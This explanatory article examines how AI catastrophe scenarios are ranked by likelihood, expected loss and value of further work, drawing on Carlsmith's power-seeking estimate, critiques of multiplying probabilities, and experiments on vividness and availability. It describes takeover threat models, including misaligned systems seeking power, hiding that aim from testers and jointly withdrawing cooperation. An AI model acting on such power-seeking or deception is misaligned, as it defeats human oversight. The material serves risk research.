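# How AI catastrophe scenarios are compared and ranked

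## What a risk scenario is and what a ranking compares

Researchers have described many ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. In some, an AI system escapes human control and takes power. In others, people use AI to make weapons, or let machines take over so much of their work and their institutions that they have little say over anything. AI companies compare these scenarios to decide what to test their models for, regulators to decide what to require of the companies, and donors and researchers to decide what to fund or work on.

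People who work on AI risk have to compare scenarios because they don't have enough money and attention to address every danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, start from an earlier synthesis of 74 frameworks that contained 1,725 documented AI risks, most of which fit into 24 groups. They asked 272 experts to rate each group separately, since earlier surveys had mostly covered the danger from AI as a whole. An overall estimate is little help in deciding which risks to work on. Two people can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, while one wants to spend everything on containing rogue systems and the other worries about pandemics. They disagree partly about how the world works. They may also be using different criteria, which is easier to clear up: one may be thinking of the most likely route to catastrophe, and the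 other of the route where a little more effort would do the most good.

### Scenarios, threat models and degrees of harm

A risk scenario, or pathway, describes a causal route from the development or use of AI to a catastrophe. For example, "A criminal group uses a language model to design a pathogen, grows it and releases it" is a scenario, though it has little detail. The claim "AI could end civilisation" doesn't count, because it includes no route.

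A threat model is a scenario that specifies the actor or system, the capability needed and the harm in enough detail to guide tests and safeguards. Turning the pathogen story into a threat model requires specifying how skilled the group is, which laboratory step it can't complete without help, and how much help it would need to complete that step. A company can then test whether its AI model gives that much help.

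Terminology varies between sources. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, divides a threat model into a development model of how people come to build a powerful AI system and a risk model of how that system leads to existential catastrophe (Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*). He wanted both models to assume the same kind of system, and he thought the field did not yet have compelling examples. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that build the most advanced models, uses "risk modelling" for specifying pathways because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "risk scenarios" and "threat models" side by side.

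The distinction matters because many of the pathways people rank are still only scenarios. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or systematically comparing their importance.

A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of a catastrophe without being its immediate cause. A race between AI developers is the usual example, because it may push a company to release a system that it has not properly tested. Lists of AI risks often mix factors with pathways. The 24 groups that Saeri and colleagues used include "competitive dynamics" as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so ranking the whole list means comparing a contributor to many catastrophes with one type of catastrophe.

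Scenarios also differ in the size of the harm. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential to thrive. The second part broadens the definition to include futures where billions of people are alive and even comfortable but have permanently lost control of what happens to them.

Catastrophic harm is very large harm short of that, and here the thresholds differ so much that a bare "catastrophic" tells a reader almost nothing:

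- The State of California, in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), sets the bar at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, speaks of "severe harm" and means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a threshold of more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democratic norms.

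No single order of strictness runs through these. OpenAI's bar is far lower than the experts' on deaths and higher on money.

### The pathways

In a single-system takeover, one misaligned AI system, whose goals differ from those its makers intended, quickly gains enough power to override all human control. The scenario requires a system much more capable than anything that might otherwise stop it, including other AI systems.

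Takeover by many systems does not require this. In this scenario, many AI systems, perhaps built by rival companies, have all learned in training to seek influence, and people have come to depend on them. No single system could take over alone, but humans lose control when many of the systems stop cooperating with people at about the same time.

In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any coordinated seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, and that this incentive weakens as the need disappears.

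The idea of accumulative collapse comes from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). The paper contrasts decisive pathways, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, with accumulative ones, in which smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

Gradual disempowerment and accumulative collapse make different predictions, although *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines them under the heading "gradual loss of control". Accumulative collapse requires things to break, whereas gradual disempowerment could proceed in an economy that is growing fast and looks healthy by every familiar measure, while people's share of the decisions shrinks.

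The remaining pathways depend on what people choose to do with AI. Misuse means deliberately using it to cause mass harm, for instance by engineering a pandemic or attacking power and water systems.

An AI-aggravated war is a war between humans that developments in AI make more likely or more destructive. The immediate cause of death may be a nuclear weapon used on a human's orders, but the catastrophe would not have happened without the developments in AI.

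In a seizure of power by a human group, a few people, such as the leaders of a government or a company, use AI to take control and keep it. Coup plotters have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and AI systems that do the same work could remove that check. The systems may function exactly as their owners wish. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, refers readers to Tom Davidson's discussion of such AI-enabled coups.

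Risk categories can overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system which helps to make a bioweapon could plausibly belong to two of their groups, "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". One scenario can also lead to another. A failed coup could start a war, and a partly disempowered society might put up little resistance to a takeover. Anyone who adds up probabilities across pathways needs a rule for such cases to avoid counting the same catastrophe twice.

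### Likelihood, expected loss and the value of more work

"The biggest AI risk" can mean several things. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequence. Her example of the last is a medical chatbot that gives wrong advice 1% of the time. Each error costs an average of $500,000 in liability, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. None of the four covers how much of the risk an extra dollar would remove, which is what a donor most wants to know.

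A ranking by likelihood puts the most probable pathway first. It depends on a time limit and an assumption about what people will do in the meantime. A pathway that takes forty years cannot rank high on a five-year list, even if it is very likely to happen eventually. Saeri and colleagues asked about the five years to late 2030, once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards and once assuming that people adopt pragmatic ones.

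It also matters whether a figure is conditional. The unconditional probability of a scenario is simply the chance that it happens. Its conditional probability is the share of AI catastrophes, supposing one happens, that would take this route. The two are connected by a multiplication:

chance of the scenario = chance of any AI catastrophe × the scenario's conditional probability

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% and another puts it at 2%, and both think that half of all such catastrophes would be gradual disempowerment. Their conditional figures for disempowerment are both 50%, but their unconditional figures are 25% and 1%. If they also agreed on the other pathways' shares, they would rank the pathways identically. Conditional figures are useful for debating which AI danger to study first, but not for deciding whether to study AI dangers or, say, asteroids.

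A ranking by expected loss multiplies each pathway's probability by its severity. As Saeri and colleagues describe it, the risk-management standard ISO 31000 recommends roughly this approach, ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then spending in proportion. But severity is hard to put on one scale. California's law pairs a threshold of $1 billion with one of 50 casualties, or $20 million per casualty. The experts' rubric pairs $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. Nobody wrote these thresholds as exchange rates, but anyone who multiplies by severity has to pick some rate. Saeri and colleagues suspect that authoritarian lock-in, one of their anchors for catastrophic harm, is closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

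A ranking by the value of additional work asks where the next unit of effort would do most. The usual tool rates importance, tractability and neglectedness. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* the first two go by the names of scale and solvability. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how little effort the problem gets already. Written as ratios, the terms cancel and leave the quantity wanted:

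good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage rise in resources) × (percentage rise in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The last ratio is why neglect counts in a problem's favour. An extra $1 million is a 10% rise for a field that spends $10 million a year, but a 0.1% rise for one that spends $1 billion. Early money also tends to go to the best opportunities, so later money achieves less. But neglect alone doesn't make a problem a good choice. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and has only a handful of institutes working on its physical causes. It may still be a poor choice because many scientists expect it to be very hard to solve.

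### An invented example

The figures below are made up only to show that the three rankings can differ. Severity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the loss of everything humanity has and could have. The fourth column gives the proportion of each problem's risk that the same extra sum of money would remove if spent on that problem. Expected loss is probability times severity, and the value of the work is expected loss times that proportion.

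| Scenario (invented figures) | Probability | Severity | Risk removed by extra work | Expected loss | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 4% | 1.0 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 10% | 0.6 | 0.5% | 0.06 | 0.0003 |
| Pandemic misuse | 6% | 0.15 | 10% | 0.009 | 0.0009 |

People who accept every number in the table could still name different priorities, depending on which measure they rank by. Disempowerment is the most likely scenario, followed by pandemic misuse and then takeover. Disempowerment also ranks first by expected loss, but takeover passes pandemic misuse because a takeover is so much worse when it happens. Pandemic misuse ranks first by the value of the work, with takeover close behind and disempowerment last.

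Some of these rankings are sensitive to their inputs. Takeover ties with pandemic misuse on the value of work if the extra money removes 2.25% of takeover risk instead of 2%, and no one can estimate that figure to within a quarter of a percentage point. Disempowerment ranks first on expected loss only while its severity stays above 0.4, and severity is partly a question of values. 80,000 Hours lists the objection that a future run by AI systems might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives. A reader who holds that view might set the severity at 0.2, which would put disempowerment behind takeover.

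The low figure for how much extra work could reduce the risk of disempowerment is also invented, but it has some basis. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment, and 80,000 Hours calls the best interventions unclear. This may be because few people have looked for them. When hardly anyone has worked on a problem, as 80,000 Hours also notes, it could turn out to be easier than it seems, and finding that out would be useful. If the extra money removed 1.5% of the risk instead of 0.5%, disempowerment would tie for first place.

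A scenario's conditional probability can rise even when the scenario itself is no more likely. Suppose that these are the only three routes and that no two ever happen together. The total chance of catastrophe is then 20%, and disempowerment has a conditional probability of 50%. If better safeguards cut pandemic misuse from 6% to 1%, the total falls to 15% and the conditional probability of disempowerment rises to 67%, although the chance of disempowerment is still 10%. Someone who followed only the conditional figures might think that disempowerment had become more dangerous.

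Rankings also depend on how narrowly each scenario is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems, such as "combating malaria", tend to look more pressing than broad ones, such as "global health". In the table, pandemic misuse is one kind of misuse, while disempowerment covers changes across the economy, culture and the state. A scenario covering only one part of disempowerment, such as the loss of human judges from the courts, would rank lower by likelihood. It could rank higher by value of work, because extra work on it might achieve far more.

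### Where the form of a description comes in

People usually estimate a scenario's probability, its severity and the effect of work on it after reading or hearing a description. Descriptions differ in ways that may not correspond to any of the three, including vividness and causal proximity. Vividness is how concrete, easy to picture and emotionally engaging a description is, whatever the scenario's probability. An hour-by-hour account of a takeover is vivid. Causal proximity is how few steps, human decisions and years lie between an AI system and the harm. It is high when an AI system itself launches a cyberattack and low when one slowly makes voters irrelevant.

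Vividness may distort judgments of likelihood through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily instances of it come to mind. A reader may assign a higher probability to a scenario she can picture than to one she can only follow as an argument. Causal proximity is harder to assess, because a route with more necessary steps really can be less probable. Readers would misjudge likelihood if they treated the number of steps in the written scenario as the number actually needed.

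Expected loss inherits any error in the probability, and misjudging the severity may add another. The severity of a million deaths from a pathogen is easier to feel than that of a permanent loss of influence that has no clear date and no direct deaths, even if people would rate the loss of influence as worse after careful thought. Proximity can also determine which harms people consider at all. California's definition covers only damage from a single incident, so it largely excludes harm that builds up over decades across thousands of firms and offices.

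In the ranking by value of work, these effects oppose each other. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* observes that people often end up working on whichever issue grabs their attention first. If a vivid scenario draws in researchers and money, it becomes less neglected, and the next dollar spent on it should buy less, just when it feels most urgent. Causally close scenarios may deserve a higher tractability rating. A company can check this year whether its model helps someone grow a pathogen, but it has no comparable test for whether a country's citizens are losing control of the state. But a long causal chain gives people more places to break it.

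## How likely is a pathway? Steps, alternatives and missing branches

If a catastrophe requires several things to happen, a forecaster can estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gave each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true. He counted takeovers by one system or by many, but left out scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

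| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People become able, at a feasible cost, to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
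| Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

Carlsmith described all these numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. The breakdown is still useful to someone who distrusts the total, because it shows where two people disagree. If a reader accepts Carlsmith's other figures but thinks the first premise is no longer in doubt, the total is about 8%. If the reader instead gives an 80% chance each to safe systems being difficult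 to build and to power-seeking growing out of control, the total is about 21%.

The answer also depends on how a forecaster summarises her uncertainty. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Bates argues that means mislead when the plausible values span several orders of magnitude. A few very dangerous possibilities can indeed dominate the mean, but they may be exactly what a decision-maker should worry about. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 40%, the risk is probably 1%, but anyone who has to bet on the outcome should use the average, 4.9%.

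### What extra detail does to a probability

Multiplying steps relies on the conjunction rule:

chance of A and B = chance of A × chance of B given A

The second factor can't exceed 1, so A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. Every future in which an AI system takes power in 2031 after copying itself to rented servers is also a future in which an AI system takes power. Adding detail to a scenario can lower its probability but never raise it. A long narrative with specific dates, such as *AI 2027*, a story about AI development published in 2025, is almost certain to be wrong in some details. People often break this rule, most famously in the Linda experiment, where most participants said that a woman was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

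The rule compares two claims on the same evidence, so a reader can still learn from a story. Someone who had never thought of a way for software to pay for its own servers may reasonably raise her estimate of AI takeover after reading about one, as long as she considers the story less probable than takeover in general.

Adding a premise to an argument also differs from adding a detail to a story if the premise only splits up something the argument already required. Carlsmith's appendix compresses his six premises into three, with figures of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again arrives at about 5%. The number of premises shouldn't change the answer, but this match is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because he had cross-checked the figures and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

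### When the steps depend on each other

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that people who multiply the probabilities of many steps usually get a figure that is much too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver divided Trump's path into six stages, gave each about 50% and arrived at roughly 2%.

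Yudkowsky, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), argues that Silver probably judged the later stages by his existing picture of Trump, when he should have imagined how he would see Trump after Trump had won all the earlier ones.

This mistake can make a large difference. Suppose a catastrophe needs four steps, and AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. The catastrophe then happens about 66% of the time in the hard case (0.9⁴) and almost never in the easy case, so its overall probability is about 33%. Averaging the two cases first gives each step a probability of 50%, and multiplying the four steps gives only 6%.

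Carlsmith's figures are conditional, so they don't formally treat the steps as independent. Critics doubt that anyone can adjust the later estimates enough to reflect the earlier steps. If misaligned systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, then safe systems have proved hard to build and people have failed to heed the warnings, so the chances of containing the next failure look poor. Carlsmith acknowledges this but still gives the final escalation only a 40% probability, because he thinks humanity might respond effectively once the damage is that large.

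*Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on Arbital, a reference website that Yudkowsky helped create, describes another problem, people's reluctance to call anything 90% likely. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates, followed by a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Both figures might have seemed overconfident to a reader who knew that people's 90% predictions often fail. But a forecaster who never gives any step more than 80% can't give a chain of ten steps more than about 11%, whatever the evidence.

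None of this shows that Carlsmith's 5% is too low. Some events need many unlikely things to happen, and he points out that an argument with very few premises can obscure how much it requires. Someone who defends a low product of probabilities has to show that each probability fully accounts for the earlier steps and that the catastrophe needs every step. A critic has to do more than name the fallacy, and say which step deserves a higher probability and what common cause links it to the earlier ones.

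### Many routes to the same outcome

Carlsmith accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false. People might, for instance, build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. For this reason, he calls his total a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, thinks this gets the structure of the problem backwards. In 2022 he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%, and argued that survival, not ruin, needs many things to go right. Researchers have to solve the technical problem, the organisation that builds the AI has to use the solution well, and the rest of the world has to be in a state that lets it. Ruin is therefore disjunctive, meaning that any one of these failures is enough to cause it. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies the same reasoning to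 a single step, the claim that AI systems capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. It argues that an initial advantage in speed alone, or in mathematical ability alone, might be enough.

How much extra routes add to the probability of catastrophe depends on how much they overlap. Suppose there are four routes, each with a probability of 5%. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the chance of catastrophe is 18.5%. If no two can happen together, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If they overlap fully, so that any one happening means all of them happen, it is 5%, the same as for one route.

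If the routes partly overlap, the chance that at least one happens falls in between. Suppose all four routes require AI systems that can deceive the people testing them, there is a 10% chance of such systems, and each route has an independent 50% chance if they exist. Each route still has a probability of 5%, but the chance that at least one happens is 9.4%.

A shared cause makes a chain of steps more probable than the product of their separate probabilities, but it makes the chance that at least one of several routes occurs lower than the formula for independent routes implies. A critic who argues that the difficulty of controlling AI links all of Carlsmith's steps therefore can't consistently treat the routes to takeover as independent.

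The same problem affects Soares's conditions for survival. If three things have to go right and each has a 50% chance, the chance of survival is 12.5% if they are independent. But it is higher if a world sensible enough to solve the technical problem would also be better at running AI companies, as it might be. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the corresponding danger in listing many ways to fail. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance of catastrophe, but if the correct figure for each were 1%, the total would be less than 10%. Few people can tell a 1% chance of something unprecedented from a 5% chance.

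Supporters of the disjunctive argument have to show that the routes have separate causes, so that closing one would leave the others open. They also have to defend a probability for each route, since a long list alone proves little. Their opponents need to find a bottleneck that every route passes through. For the takeover routes, one candidate is the requirement that AI systems both want power and can hide that they want it. That requirement has little bearing on a war between humans or a pandemic caused by terrorists, which is one reason estimates for "AI catastrophe" as a whole can be higher than Carlsmith's without contradicting him.

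### Branches missing from the list

Both methods can only use the steps and routes that somebody has thought of, and the evidence suggests that people don't allow nearly enough for the ones they have missed.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a system's failure into branches. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Some participants saw a tree without three of the named branches, so failures of those kinds belonged under "all other problems".

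Participants who saw the full tree assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems" and about 39% to the starting system, ignition and vandalism combined. Participants whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%. They assigned most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see.

Expertise reduces the tendency to allow too little for missing branches but does not eliminate it. Fischhoff and colleagues found that experienced mechanics also made this error. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than people who knew less, but still did not adjust fully. The mechanics had seen many cars fail to start, whereas nobody who estimates the share of AI catastrophes missing from a list has seen an AI catastrophe.

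How a list is divided also affects people's judgments. In the *Fault trees* experiments, people judged a branch to be more important when it was split into two. Adding detail without splitting branches had only small effects.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and a person judges one hypothesis against another by comparing their support:

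judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

"Death in an accident" covers the same deaths as "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident". People usually judge the longer version more probable, because it reminds them of possibilities they would otherwise overlook or underweight. Unpacking a hypothesis in this way raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

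An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect a comparison of AI risks. Suppose that "AI takeover" and "any other AI catastrophe" each have a support of 3 in someone's mind, so she judges that half of AI catastrophes would be takeovers. Then a colleague replaces "any other AI catastrophe" with misuse, war and gradual disempowerment, each with a support of 2. The alternatives now have a total support of 6, so takeover's share falls to a third, even though she has learned nothing about takeover.

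Support theory doesn't fit all the evidence. It implies that people's probabilities for two hypotheses that together cover every possibility add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Even if support theory is wrong, the list of categories still affects people's estimates. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports that these estimates tend towards equal shares for whatever categories the questioner uses. Someone with little idea of the answer will give each of four categories something near 25%, and each of ten something near 10%.

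The way researchers divide a list of AI scenarios therefore influences the ranking. A list that divides misuse into biological weapons, cyberattacks and attacks on infrastructure, but puts every kind of takeover on one line, will tend to raise the total for misuse. Dividing takeover by the number of systems involved would tend to raise the total for takeover instead. Researchers can check for this effect by giving different experts different versions of the list. They should also be suspicious of a small figure for "other". Researchers surveyed in 2020 gave about 20% to scenarios outside the list, and the car experiment suggests that even this could be too low.

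### Predicting the outcome without the route

Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict catastrophe without knowing which branches lead to it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI much better than humans at almost every mental task. They don't claim to know how this would happen. They compare the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human player. An amateur can't predict Stockfish's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish, but he can predict that he will lose.

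This form of argument is legitimate, and the conjunction rule supports it. The amateur can lose in so many ways that defeat can be nearly certain even though each particular sequence of moves is very improbable. Likewise, showing that a particular takeover story wouldn't work does little to weaken the claim that a superintelligence would win somehow.

The chess analogy is weaker as evidence that a superintelligence would win. People are confident that the chess engine Stockfish will win because it has played an enormous number of games against opponents of known strength. There is no such record for superintelligences against civilisations, so although the chess example shows that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it, it doesn't show that human extinction is such an outcome.

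Chess also gives both players equal armies and a fixed set of rules. A strong player who starts without enough of her pieces will lose to a weak one. An AI might start without factories, laboratories or soldiers, and Carlsmith stresses that its success would depend on its opposition as well as its own abilities. Its opponents might have capable AI systems of their own. He also warns against treating "better than human" as though it meant "arbitrarily capable". Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence's advantage is, by definition, far greater than any ordinary human advantage. That reply is fair if the first dangerous system is that capable, but less so if people first meet systems that are only somewhat better than they are. The AI would also be at less of a disadvantage if people had already given it control of the factories.

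The largest gap in the chess analogy concerns the AI's goals. Programmers built Stockfish to win, whereas a superintelligence would threaten humanity only if its goals conflicted with human survival. The book has a separate argument for expecting that conflict, which is that developers grow modern AI systems through training and have little control over the goals that emerge. The chess analogy supports only the claim that humans would lose if a conflict came. To estimate the probability of extinction, one still has to estimate how likely it is that someone will build a superintelligence with current methods and that its goals would conflict with ours, which involves many of the steps on Carlsmith's list.

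### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't use any of these estimates. They don't object to using the estimates in research or private decisions. But they argue that a government must justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that it can't do so with a probability unless a sound method was used to estimate it.

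An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no comparable past cases. Data about present-day AI don't replace them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny estimate, if it gave one at all, and that the estimate would describe existing technology rather than the future systems that worry people.

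A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Astronomers, for example, observe thousands of small asteroid impacts and use physics to estimate how often huge ones should occur and how much damage they would do. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.

That leaves personal judgment, and informed people's judgments differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and skilled general forecasters spend months in 2022 trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median general forecaster put it at 0.38%.

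Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records can't show whose judgment to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event and differ only in that one never reports a figure below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. With one standard method of scoring forecasts, it would take about a hundred million predictions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, and with another, about a trillion.

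This is a strong argument against treating 1% as different from one in a million, but a weaker one against someone who thinks the risk is 10%. Forecasters make many ordinary predictions in that range, and their records can show whether things they call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time. However, no scoring method can show whether skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting the behaviour of superhuman machines.

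Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful for policy. Hickman disclosed working for Metaculus, a forecasting website. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised what may be a more damaging objection, that uncertainty weakens arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is also a judgment about the probability of unprecedented events. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't help estimate how large the risk is.

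Narayanan and Kapoor prefer government policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) builds on this to argue for resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from unforeseen failures. It favours measures such as incident reporting and stronger defences in the places attackers target, and opposes restricting powerful models to a few actors, partly because doing so creates single points of failure. Resilience is a sensible response to missing branches because it doesn't require a complete list of them.

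Relying on resilience still requires forecasting. Resilience works if society survives the first serious failure and can learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a misaligned superintelligence would allow no second attempt, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, with time to adapt. Choosing between these positions requires some view of how likely each is.

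Some measures also reduce the risk from one pathway but increase it from another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting frontier models to governments and trusted parties, which may reduce some risks but worsen the concentration of power. Policymakers considering such a restriction therefore have no option that is safe on every estimate. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests that analysts express their uncertainty with tools other than probability. He accepts that experts' subjective judgment may be the best evidence available, so better tools would help analysts describe the disagreement more honestly but wouldn't resolve it.

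If forecasters overestimate the probability of every pathway by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change. The ranking can be wrong if they overestimate some pathways more than others, for instance because those are easier to imagine.

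## What experiments show about vividness and judged probability

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people think an event is more likely when they can easily remember, imagine or picture it. The evidence is fairly good that ease of remembering or imagining has this effect. The evidence for vividness is weaker, and most experiments on vividness didn't measure judged probability.

*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) describes a widely used definition of vividness from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. Under this definition, information is vivid if it holds attention and excites the imagination because it is emotionally interesting, concrete, rich in images, and close to the audience in time, space or sensory experience. Closeness in time overlaps with causal proximity, so an experiment that changes both can't show which one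 mattered.

Vivid descriptions often have other features that might change a reader's estimate. Each example below isolates one feature as far as possible.

| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness | How concrete, easy to picture and emotionally engaging a description is | A giant green octopus plays the trumpet in a bank |
| Detail | How many particulars a description contains | An insurance policy lists forty exclusions by clause number |
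| Ease of recall | How readily past cases come to mind | Socks go missing in the wash: most people remember cases, but few can say how it happens |
| Ease of imagining | How readily someone can think of a way for the event to happen | A town you have never visited moves its rubbish collection to Thursday |
| Narrative coherence | How well the parts of an account explain one another | A central bank sells bonds, so their price falls, yields rise and firms invest less |
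| Dread | How much fear the prospect causes | An official warns of "a grave threat" and refuses to say what it is |

Nobody thinks the octopus is likely, so vividness alone doesn't make people believe something. It could still make an event they already consider possible seem more likely.

### Remembering and imagining

In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This is usually sensible, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to remember.

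In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but people find it easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 participants chose the first position for most of the letters. In another experiment, participants heard 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 participants wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A separate group remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others.

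The experimenters could find the correct answer to both questions by counting. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems too unusual for past cases to help, people construct a story that leads to it, and judge the event likely if a convincing story comes to mind. They thought, for example, that a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war could temporarily make viewers think such a war more likely. This is very close to the worry about vivid AI scenarios, but they didn't test it and instead expected readers to recognize it from their own experience.

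Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event makes people judge it more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought him more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of its results over the season were no different. Asking some students to explain the event they had imagined did not add to the effect.

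Imagining can also make an event seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues had students read that an illness was spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the illness, those who imagined having the easy symptoms judged themselves more likely to catch it, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones judged themselves less likely to.

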